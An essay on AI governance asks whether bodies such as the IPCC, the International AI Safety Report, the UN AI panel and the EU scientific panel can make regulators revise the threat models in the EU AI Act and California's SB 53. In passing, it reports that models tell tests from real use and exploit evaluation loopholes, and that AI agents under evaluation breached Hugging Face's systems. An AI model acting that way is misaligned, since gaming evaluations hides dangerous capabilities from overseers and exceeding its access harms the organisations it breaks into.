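# Independent scientific assessment bodies and the revision of AI regulators' threat models

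## What scientific assessment bodies do, and the argument that they can correct a regulator

Governments have long asked groups of experts to judge what existing research shows on a question and how certain the findings are. The best-known such group is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for its member governments since 1988. Between 2023 and 2026, governments created three bodies that do similar work for artificial intelligence (AI): the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), and a panel of scientists who advise the European Union's AI Office under the EU AI Act (the EU Panel).

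All three arrived while governments were already regulating AI or preparing to. Rules for a new technology rest on assumptions about what can go wrong with it, and those assumptions may be wrong from the start or become wrong a few years later. One hope for the new bodies is that independent scientists will notice such errors and get regulators to correct them. The United Nations, in its *FAQ* on the UN Panel, calls the panel an early-warning system that will help policymakers anticipate risks instead of reacting to them.

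### Regimes and threat models

A *regime* is the set of laws, codes, agencies and agreements that govern a technology. A *threat model* is a regulator's working account of which harms to expect, where they would come from and how they would happen; the term comes from computer security. Lawmakers who set up a regime build a threat model into its definitions, thresholds and the powers it gives officials. This original threat model is the regime's *founding framing*. A *scientific assessment* is an organised judgement by a group of experts of what existing research shows and how certain the findings are.

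Suppose a school has a pupil with a severe nut allergy. The head bans nuts from lunchboxes and posts a teacher at the door with the power to check the boxes and confiscate any nuts. The rules and the teacher are the regime. The threat model behind them is that an allergic reaction will come from children sharing food brought from home. The founding framing is the part of this threat model that has become fixed in the rules: a definition of "nut", a checkpoint at the door, and a power that covers only lunchboxes. If the head then asks three allergy doctors to read the published studies, and they conclude that most reactions in schools start in the canteen kitchen, their conclusion is a scientific assessment.

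The teacher could do the job perfectly for years without discovering the mistake. The teacher inspects only lunchboxes, so the head learns only about lunchboxes, and a fall in the number of confiscated nuts would look like success. The example also shows two kinds of change. If the doctors advise adding almonds to the list, the head amends a rule and the threat model stays the same. If they point to the kitchen, the head needs a new power, a different inspector and some willingness to admit that the old checks missed the main danger. Regulators make the first kind of change all the time, but the second kind is at issue here.

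### What assessors leave to others

Assessors review existing research and do no new research themselves. The IPCC (2024) describes its authors' work as assessing published literature, using defined terms for how certain each conclusion is and noting where the literature contains several perspectives. The General Assembly gave the UN Panel the same kind of job, synthesising and analysing existing research. Such a group adds a judgement about the studies as a whole: how far they agree, how good they are, and what nobody has studied.

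Assessment also differs from testing AI models, which involves setting a model tasks and recording what it does. An assessor compares the results of many tests and judges what they support, including whether tests of that kind deserve trust. The second Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. That finding matters to a regulator whose rules rely on testing before release, and a single passed test would not have revealed it.

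Assessment bodies also generally do not make rules. The IPCC calls its reports policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, and the General Assembly's resolution on the UN Panel uses almost the same words. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, trace the separation of assessment from rule-making back to 1955, when the General Assembly created a committee of experts from designated member states to evaluate the effects of atomic radiation. The committee judges the evidence, and regulators such as the International Atomic Energy Agency draw on its judgement when they write safety standards. Velasco and colleagues argue that this division protects scientists' credibility and makes governments readier to use their work. The drawback they note is that the committee has no authority of its own and relies on other bodies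 to act on its findings.

### Four bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. The IPCC counts 195 governments as members. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its reports, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. Each cycle normally produces one report on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, one on mitigation, and a synthesis, with special reports on single issues in between. Governments at every level read the reports, and diplomats use them in the UN climate negotiations. Member governments approve each report's short version, the Summary for Policymakers, line by line. The seventh cycle began in July 2023, but Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 governments failed for the sixth time to agree when its reports should appear. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report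 timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that early on 4 December they settled the 2027 budget but left the timetable open.

The Safety Report is a publication with a writing team and no member states. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with shorter Key Updates between editions. More than 30 people wrote the second report, guided by over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It is written for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

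The UN General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which also sets the terms for a yearly intergovernmental forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, and in March they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel must give the Global Dialogue a summary report each year and may add thematic briefs. Its Preliminary Report, which the United Nations (2026) released on 1 July, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel's mandate continues.

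The EU Panel has the narrowest audience and the closest tie to a regulator. The European Commission recruited its 60 experts under Article 68 of the AI Act, and they took office in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. They advise national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Much of their output is advice on how to evaluate and classify models, but they can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, the panel exists to "support the enforcement activities" of the Act, and its experts may evaluate models themselves. It therefore does some testing and enforcement work, unlike the IPCC and the UN Panel. After a special meeting on loss of control in October 2026, its members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for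 information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU Panel, so agreement among the three AI bodies is weaker confirmation than agreement among unconnected bodies would be.

### The corrective argument

The case for expecting such bodies to correct a regulator needs five premises:

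1. A regime rests on a threat model that can be wrong.
2. An outside body is free to look beyond that threat model.
3. The body will state an unwelcome finding, and state it in time.
4. The finding survives contact with governments.
5. Regulators then have to answer it.

If all five premises hold, a regulator with a mistaken threat model will eventually have to confront the mistake. But the argument needs every premise, and all five together can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If each held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in three. Bodies that report every year get several attempts, which helps when a finding fails by bad luck, but much less when the same ministry blocks it each time.

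The easiest premise to accept is that a threat model can be wrong. Velasco and colleagues cite the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in support, who held that scientists work within a shared framework until anomalies accumulate and a new framework replaces it. They write that policy regimes based on the earlier knowledge may then quickly become outdated. Bengio and colleagues give a reason specific to AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so policymakers who wait may leave society exposed, and those who act early may entrench measures that do not work. Early rules are therefore the most likely to need correction, and they may also be hard to undo.

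An outside body is supposed to add the freedom to look beyond the framing a regulator was founded on. A regulator's own staff can read the same papers, but their job is to apply the existing rules, and their information comes through channels those rules created. The UN Panel's first thematic brief is an example of what this freedom can yield. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief on 21 September. It assessed an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that the governance challenge is moving from AI models to AI agents, systems that pursue tasks with some autonomy. The AI Act attaches its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI to individual models, so this finding concerns where regulators should look, and adjusting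 a threshold would not address it.

Kuhn's account also gives a reason to doubt that these bodies can correct a regulator. Velasco and colleagues note that scientific frameworks shape which questions researchers ask and which methods count as valid. A group that only synthesises existing research inherits those limits, and if scientists and lawmakers adopted the same picture of AI at the same time, the scientists may share the error they are supposed to catch. Mandates and choices of scope limit these bodies further. The UN Panel may not consider military uses of AI. In 2026 the Safety Report's team chose to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The EU Panel gets its tasks from the Act whose assumptions it might need to question, although the AI Office invited members in November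 2026 to propose their own topics.

It is hard for assessment bodies to be both candid and quick. Under the UK government's principles for the Safety Report, its writers should seek consensus, explain where and why experts disagree, and allow a note of dissenting views, which takes months. Yet solid evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, a problem described by Bengio and colleagues and, according to the United Nations' summary, in the UN Panel's Preliminary Report. Assessors face the same dilemma as regulators. If they speak early, a regulator can dismiss the finding as speculation, and if they wait for firm evidence, the harm may come first. The UN Panel published its Hugging Face brief within the season of the incident by separating what the incident showed from what might follow in more capable systems, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. Such speed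 may be easier to achieve on a single event than on a whole field.

Governments' acceptance of a finding depends on whether they had a say in the text. The IPCC's member governments approve its summaries line by line, which Velasco and colleagues judge wins their political support but may also shape what a summary emphasises or softens. The UN Panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval. They reach the public without government edits, but no government has committed itself to them, and each can treat them as someone else's opinion. Government approval therefore weakens a finding but makes it harder for the governments that approved it to dismiss. The IPCC has by far the longest record for judging how much approval weakens findings in practice.

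### What it means to force an answer

The last premise is that regulators *have to* answer, which covers three kinds of force. One is legal obligation, where a statute requires an official to reply to the experts, give reasons, or decide by a certain date. Among the AI bodies, only the EU Panel comes near this. Its members can adopt a qualified alert by simple majority when they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category that brings heavier duties for the developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), such an alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures. This permits the Commission to act without obliging it to. An alert also concerns one model, whereas a mistaken threat model affects how the regulator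 treats all of them. The UN resolution is weaker still, since it only encourages UN agencies to consider the panel's contributions, and the Global Dialogue, where the panel presents its report, has no power to regulate or enforce.

A finding can influence a regulator without any statute if legislators, voters, allied governments or opposing negotiators take it up and make it politically hard to ignore. In climate diplomacy, governments have deadlocked six times over the IPCC's timetable. They disagree about whether all three main reports should be out before the global stocktake of 2028, the formal review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation afterwards, and they frame their case around developing countries. Whatever the governments' motives, the repeated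 deadlock suggests that they expect the reports to matter.

The third kind is loss of credibility. A regulator who keeps repeating an account that the relevant scientists have publicly rejected may lose the trust of judges, companies and fellow regulators, even if no one imposes a penalty. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, appealed to this when he said the inequalities described in the Preliminary Report were now on the record and "impossible to set aside". Officials set expert reports aside often enough that his statement was more a hope than a description. This kind of force also depends on the experts' standing, since a regulator loses little by ignoring a panel that others regard as partisan or captured.

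None of the three determines the answer. The head of the school could reply to the doctors that the canteen already cooks without nuts and that the lunchbox checks will stay, and might be right, because assessors make mistakes too. A regulator that examines a finding and rejects it for stated reasons has revisited its threat model. But if the law demands only a reply, a regulator may be able to comply by thanking the panel and filing the report, without revisiting the model.

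## How a theory of risk is written into rules

The EU AI Act, the code of practice that supplements it and California's SB 53 each contain a theory of what can go wrong. Laws seldom state their threat models outright, and a regulator must identify a threat model before it can revisit it. Officials who apply a law's definitions and thresholds every day may come to treat them as facts about the technology.

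### The training threshold in the EU AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, as the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains. Developers of models "with systemic risk" must assess and reduce such risks and report serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications).

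The reasoning behind the number is in the Act's definitions, which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reprints. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is one that is specific to these capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the companies that build on a model.

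These provisions assume that more computation in training makes a model more capable, that the most capable models bring dangers that weaker ones do not, and that those dangers spread into the products other companies build with those models. A regulator who accepts these assumptions can find the dangerous models by asking developers how much computation they used.

Critics have challenged each step of the reasoning behind training-compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that computing power also matters at inference, when a finished model is run, but the threshold does not count it. The paper cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of computation at inference.

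The link between advanced models and grave dangers is weaker still for some harms. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) gives the example of "nudification", in which people use image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of real people. It also describes a "moving target problem". Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the best models available, a model can drop out of the class when better ones arrive, even though its uses and risks haven't changed. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) argues that the Act assumes dangers spread in a mostly straight line from model to system to user. In practice, developers train models on the outputs of other models, and companies combine several models in one product.

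Some of the threshold's mistakes can be corrected without changing the law. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The paper argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because the Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model's capabilities mean it should not be classed as posing systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, a 2025 post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Neither route helps much with nudification, because although the Commission may consider a weaker model's impact, the risk must still be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

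These definitions now have financial consequences. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice sets out how developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains:

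- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Any such list includes only some of the possible risks. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* notes that an MIT database contains about 1,600 AI risks in seven domains.

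Signatories must also compile their own list of possible risks beyond the four named ones. The examples they draw on include threats to public mental health, the environment and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. They must take account of relevant information from the EU Panel, so the panel's findings can reach companies without any change in the law. But a risk stays on the list only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires it to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could list the danger that long conversations with a chatbot worsen a user's depression, then remove it because older and weaker models hold the same kind of conversation. Adding a fifth named risk would be fairly easy, but it would not change the test for the unnamed ones.

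Bengio chaired both the Safety Report and one of the working groups for the Code, so the report is not a fully independent check on the Code's choice of these four risks.

### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk" and to regularly send the state their assessments of that risk from their internal use of models. The law covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts a developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), New York's RAISE Act uses the same level of harm as SB 53 to define a catastrophe.

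SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

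Three invented cases show how the conditions combine.

| What the developer foresees | More than 50 people in one incident? | Listed conduct by the model? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With expert-level help from the model, a group makes a nerve agent and kills 60 people in one attack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| With the model's help in choosing a route, a group drives a truck into a crowd and kills 60 people | Yes | No | No |
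| 1,000 people kill themselves after 1,000 separate conversations with a chatbot that runs on the model | No | No | No |

The chatbot deaths do not meet the harm condition because each conversation is a separate incident with one death. A lawyer might argue that the release of the model was the single incident, but the conduct condition would still be an obstacle. The conversations did not provide help with a weapon, the model has not evaded anyone's control, and a court would have to find that a human who said the same things had committed one of the listed crimes.

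The state would probably not learn of these deaths through SB 53 either. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", and a single death is enough if loss of control or stolen model weights caused it, but a chatbot that talks to its users as its developer intended involves neither. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, which could list few or no incidents for a year in which all 1,000 people died.

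The definition has advantages. A developer can compare a planned release with it, and investigators can count the victims of a single attack and trace what the model contributed. Establishing how many of 1,000 suicides would have happened without the chatbot would be far harder. Numbers also make it possible to calculate expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its size. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes basing limits on misuse on expected harm, after subtracting the harm that would occur without AI. If the nerve-agent attack had a one in a hundred chance of happening in a year, its expected toll would be 0.6 deaths. If a chatbot caused even a tenth of the 1,000 deaths each year, its toll would be 100. In this example, requiring a single incident excludes the larger expected harm.

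Lawmakers could defend that choice. A sudden mass killing can overwhelm hospitals and leaves no time to learn from earlier, smaller cases, whereas officials can observe a slow rise in deaths and act on it. Lawmakers may also have other laws in mind. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes that some states were considering separate bills on companion chatbots and AI in mental health treatment. An outside assessor would have to check whether other laws cover a risk missing from SB 53 before concluding that California had overlooked it.

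### A number, an instrument or the theory itself

*Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall 1993) classifies policy changes into three orders, based on a study of British economic policy between 1970 and 1989. A policy has goals, instruments for reaching them, and settings for those instruments. If the goal is to relieve poverty among the old, a state pension is the instrument and the weekly amount is its setting. Hall calls a change of setting a first-order change and a change of instrument a second-order change. A third-order change alters settings, instruments and goals together, including which goals come first. It reflects a change in what Hall calls the policy paradigm, the framework of ideas through which officials understand what kind of problem they face. A threat model is part of such a framework.

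Raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations would change a setting. Replacing training computation with scores on capability tests would change an instrument, and adding a fifth named risk to the Code would be a change of similar size. The theory itself would change only if lawmakers stopped assuming that grave harm comes from the most advanced models. They might then base the main duties on how companies deploy AI agents, for example, or on how many vulnerable people use a product.

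Lawmakers have already used a list to cover a case that does not fit the theory. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, takes effect in December 2026. It covers the nudification apps that critics had cited against the Act's account of systemic risk. Lawmakers added it without changing the definition of systemic risk.

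Even changing a number in a rule can take years. In April, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the EU's training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon cross it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and 10²⁵ was still in the text in late July. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses work by Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. The same paper estimates that training computation for frontier systems doubles about every six months. At that pace, it would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 20 months.

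The law also makes numbers easier to change than theories of risk. The Commission can amend the thresholds and add benchmarks by itself, while a new definition of systemic risk would need new legislation. Under a recital of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), the AI Office should consult scientists, among others, when it adjusts the threshold. California's yearly review of SB 53 covers the definitions of frontier models and developers but not the definition of "catastrophic risk". Officials seem to have similar priorities. An internal Commission list for 2026 ranked reviewing the computation threshold above reviewing the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

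Hall's history gives little reason to expect experts to bring about the larger change. Officials and specialists drove the changes of settings and instruments in Britain, largely out of public view. But politicians and journalists led the move from Keynesian economics, which used public spending to limit unemployment, to monetarism, which aimed first at inflation and tried to control it through the money supply. Most government economists were still Keynesians in 1979, when Margaret Thatcher won office with the new doctrine. The many smaller adjustments had not added up to this change. If AI policy works similarly, a scientific panel may most easily change thresholds and test methods, which matter least to the corrective argument.

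Hall's scheme has critics. Baumgartner (2013), in *Ideas and Policy Change*, compared the statistical distributions of budget changes at three levels of aggregation, found them similar, and suggested that a single process may produce changes of every size. *Paradigms and Paradox* points to the global financial crisis, which did not produce the third-order change that Hall's account implies it should have. Hall's three orders describe well what has changed, but they predict less reliably when a theory will be replaced.

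### Evidence against the theory

The Commission could test the theory that more capable models are more dangerous by recording every serious harm involving a general-purpose model, along with the model's training computation, capability test scores and number of users. If nearly all the harms came from models above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be too low, but the theory would hold. If they came from models with high test scores, whatever their training computation, the theory would still hold, but the Commission would be measuring the wrong thing. If weak models did as much serious harm per user as strong ones, the theory would be wrong, because no capability threshold would separate the dangerous models from the rest.

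A regulator could also learn about flaws in its rules from harm that occurs when companies obey them. A company that skipped its cyberattack assessment and then enabled a cyberattack has broken a sound rule. But if several companies passed every required assessment and still caused grave harm by a route that no assessment covered, the regulator would have reason to doubt the list of required assessments and perhaps the reasoning behind it.

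Hall describes how such doubts build up through what he calls, borrowing Kuhn's word, "anomalies", which are events that the prevailing ideas can neither predict nor explain. Britain's most famous anomaly was the rise of inflation and unemployment together in the 1970s, which Keynesian policymakers had not expected. Forecasts proved wrong, policies failed, and the government tried repairs, such as wage and price controls, until the old doctrine was no longer coherent. One repair is weak evidence against a theory, because every working theory needs a few. An AI regulator should start to worry when exceptions multiply and each new one covers a harm that the main definition ought to have caught.

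The breach at Hugging Face, which the UN Panel assessed, is hard to place on this scale. The Code already calls for developers to consider a model's access to tools, its interactions with other AI systems and the computing power available at inference. A defender of the current framing could therefore call the breach a loss-of-control risk that the Code anticipated, while a critic could answer that danger is still assessed one model at a time under the Act. Hall expected such standoffs, because people with rival theories often cannot agree on which data would decide between them.

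The regulator's own records will rarely be enough to show whether AI contributes to a harm. To learn whether chatbots contribute to suicides, for example, researchers would need coroners' and health records. They would have to compare heavy users with similar people who do not use chatbots, and then users of frontier models with users of older ones. Scientific assessors can combine such studies, if they exist, even when no regulator has asked for them.

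SB 53 combines a forecast about where mass harm will come from with a decision about which harms deserve this particular law. Evidence can refute the forecast, but the decision to treat a single attack differently from 1,000 separate deaths is a value judgement, and legislators might keep it after reading every study. The EU definition of systemic risk mixes forecast and value judgement more thoroughly. It excludes grave harms from weak models, so no observation could contradict the claim that systemic risks come from advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* recommends defining systemic risk separately from the criteria for which models carry the heaviest duties. Scientists could then dispute the definition on the evidence, and lawmakers would have to defend the criteria as a policy choice.

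### The case for leaving a framing alone

Companies need to know in advance which rules will apply to them. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the Act expects developers to know before they finish a model that it will cross the threshold, because training takes considerable planning. California's yearly review must also favour definitions that a developer can apply early and an outsider can verify. Companies interviewed for *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) valued the Act for its common standards and legal clarity. Clear rules also help judges, who can decide whether a developer exceeded a numerical threshold or whether an attack injured more than 50 people. They would struggle to uphold a large fine if the meaning of "systemic risk" had changed between the conduct and the hearing. One weakness of numerical thresholds is that regulators rely on developers' own figures for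 computation, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes.

A new framing also takes years to put into practice. The Commission asked European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026. The delay helped persuade lawmakers to postpone the high-risk rules, the last of which will apply in August 2028. If lawmakers replaced the framing every two or three years, companies might never fully comply with one version before the next arrived.

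Revision also gives lobbyists a chance to influence the rules. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while Bengio and other experts also supported revising it. The same change can serve both scientific and commercial purposes, and an official may not be able to tell which argument led to it. California's lawmakers faced similar pressure over SB 53, which trade groups including TechNet opposed unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California Assembly analysis.

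Hall offers evidence that a settled theory helps a government withstand such pressure. Edward Heath's government, elected in 1970 without a worked-out economic theory, reversed course when unemployment rose. Margaret Thatcher's government kept to its policy under similar pressure because monetarism gave ministers reasons not to change course. Yet by 1985 it had all but abandoned the theory's strict targets for the money supply, after its own officials found them unworkable.

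These arguments count heavily against changing the rules often, but much less against regularly examining the theory, which costs companies nothing until lawmakers act on it. Predictability also depends on the theory being roughly correct, because a serious harm that lawmakers did not anticipate can lead to hurried legislation, which is even harder for companies to plan for than a scheduled review. California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

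## Independence: who sets the question, picks the members, pays and supplies the evidence

The corrective argument's second premise is that an outside body is free to look beyond a regulator's threat model. That freedom depends on at least four things: who decides what the body studies, who picks its members, who pays for the work and what outside ties the members have, and who supplies the evidence. None of the four bodies is free in all of these respects.

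| | IPCC | Safety Report | UN Panel | EU Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Governments approve the outline of each report | The chair decides the scope, within general-purpose AI | The panel decides, except on military uses, and has offered to take on tasks from member states | The AI Office requests tasks; members may also start their own |
| Members | Governments nominate authors, and a bureau that governments elect selects them | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 people and the General Assembly votes | The European Commission selects up to 60 people after an open call |
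| Money and interests | Governments provide most of the money; authors declare interests in confidence to a committee | The UK commissioned it and staffs part of the secretariat; its principles call for openness about contributors' interests | Three governments and a private fund donate; members disclose interests to the UN, which need not publish them | The Commission pays; members may not work for AI providers, and the secretariat must publish their declarations |
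| Evidence | Published research, largely from public institutions | Published research and developers' own reports | Published research and developers' own reports | As for the other AI bodies, plus developers' documents if the AI Office agrees to request them |

The EU Panel has the strictest rules against ties to AI companies, but it is also the body most closely tied to the regulator it might need to correct. Public debate about independence is mostly about ties to industry, but a panel whose members have never taken a company's money can still fail to correct a mistaken theory of risk.

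### The agenda

The Safety Report's chair had the final say over the first edition's scope, writers and wording, under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), and no government could strike out a topic. But the subject was general-purpose AI from the start, and Bengio and colleagues traced the 2026 edition's narrower focus on the frontier to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments singled out the frontier as a source of particular safety risks. The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk rests on a similar idea. A report with this scope can show a regulator that it has drawn the frontier in the wrong place or missed a danger there, but is less likely to reveal that a harm has little to do with the frontier.

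In practice the scope is broader than it sounds. The 2026 edition still discusses fraud, fake intimate images and the labour market, and Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on criminal uses of AI-generated content remain limited. A regulator worried about nudification apps would find the harm acknowledged, but the report's stated focus is on more advanced models than those apps need.

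The UN Panel may study almost anything about AI except its military uses. In its Preliminary Report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) interpreted this limit as also excluding malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies, as far as they concern the military. It does consider misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, but says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of that risk. Although the same model could help both a terrorist cell and a state laboratory, the panel may assess only the terrorist risk. The EU AI Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so both the regulator and the assessors could miss an error at the boundary between military and non-military uses.

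Outside the military domain, the panel may choose the subjects of its thematic briefs. Under the UN General Assembly's resolution, governments can give the co-chairs their views up to twice a year, but the resolution gives them no power to assign work. The panel has nonetheless written that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This could broaden the panel's work if a government asked about a harm that AI researchers neglect. It could also let governments take up the time of the panel's forty members, who have other jobs and had only about three months between the panel's first meeting and the July report. China has already urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

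Governments can control an assessment body's agenda without narrowing it. Tony Oweke, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, compares the UN Panel with the IPCC. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke writes that governments help define the IPCC's questions while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. The IPCC wrote its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming because governments asked for it when they adopted the Paris Agreement, and many of them would find its conclusions uncomfortable.

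The EU Panel has the least control over its own time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses who works on each task after consulting the panel's chair. Members may prepare qualified alerts or start other tasks on their own initiative, but the Commission pays fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members would therefore earn a fee for helping the AI Office apply the Act's theory of risk when asked, but not for checking on their own initiative whether that theory is sound.

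### Complaints about the UN Panel's priorities

Within two weeks of the UN Panel's report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk without explaining why. They thought it gave much thinner treatment to inequality and to harms from existing systems that are spread across many people. The emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Tucker and colleagues complain that readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because the panel judged it important or because of who sits on the panel, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

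The complaint about method is stronger than the complaint about proportion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that it had concentrated on some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, which raises the question of how it ranked them. The complaint about proportion is weaker because only two of the panel's eight headline findings are mainly about advanced capabilities developing faster than the means to control them. The others deal with the concentration of AI in a few firms, poorly served languages, the dependence of many countries on foreign technology, the conditions AI needs to be useful, damage to public information, and human rights. The impression that the report is about frontier AI may come more from its presentation than from its findings. The panel's central warning on its web page for the *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with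 AI's capabilities.

Tucker and colleagues also criticize the panel for dwelling on the inadequacy of existing governance instead of building on laws such as the EU AI Act. Under the corrective argument, this criticism is strange, because a body that starts from the existing rules is less likely to notice mistakes in them. The criticism is stronger as a point about evidence. The panel concedes that there is little evidence on how well governance instruments work, so it has no better grounds for calling them inadequate than for calling them adequate.

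*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) instead criticizes the panel's definition of AI, comparing it with three earlier official definitions. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision dropped the references to human-defined objectives and to design. The EU AI Act restored only the reference to design, and the UN Panel's definition mentions neither. It describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience represented by data.

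The wording could affect where a regulator looks for danger. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose long conversations worsen a user's depression, a regulator using the panel's definition would ask what the system can do and how it came to behave that way, while one using the OECD's 2019 definition would also ask who chose its objective, and might find that a company rewarded the system for keeping people talking. The remedy would then be a rule about the company's product decisions, which a regulator would not arrive at by testing the model's capabilities.

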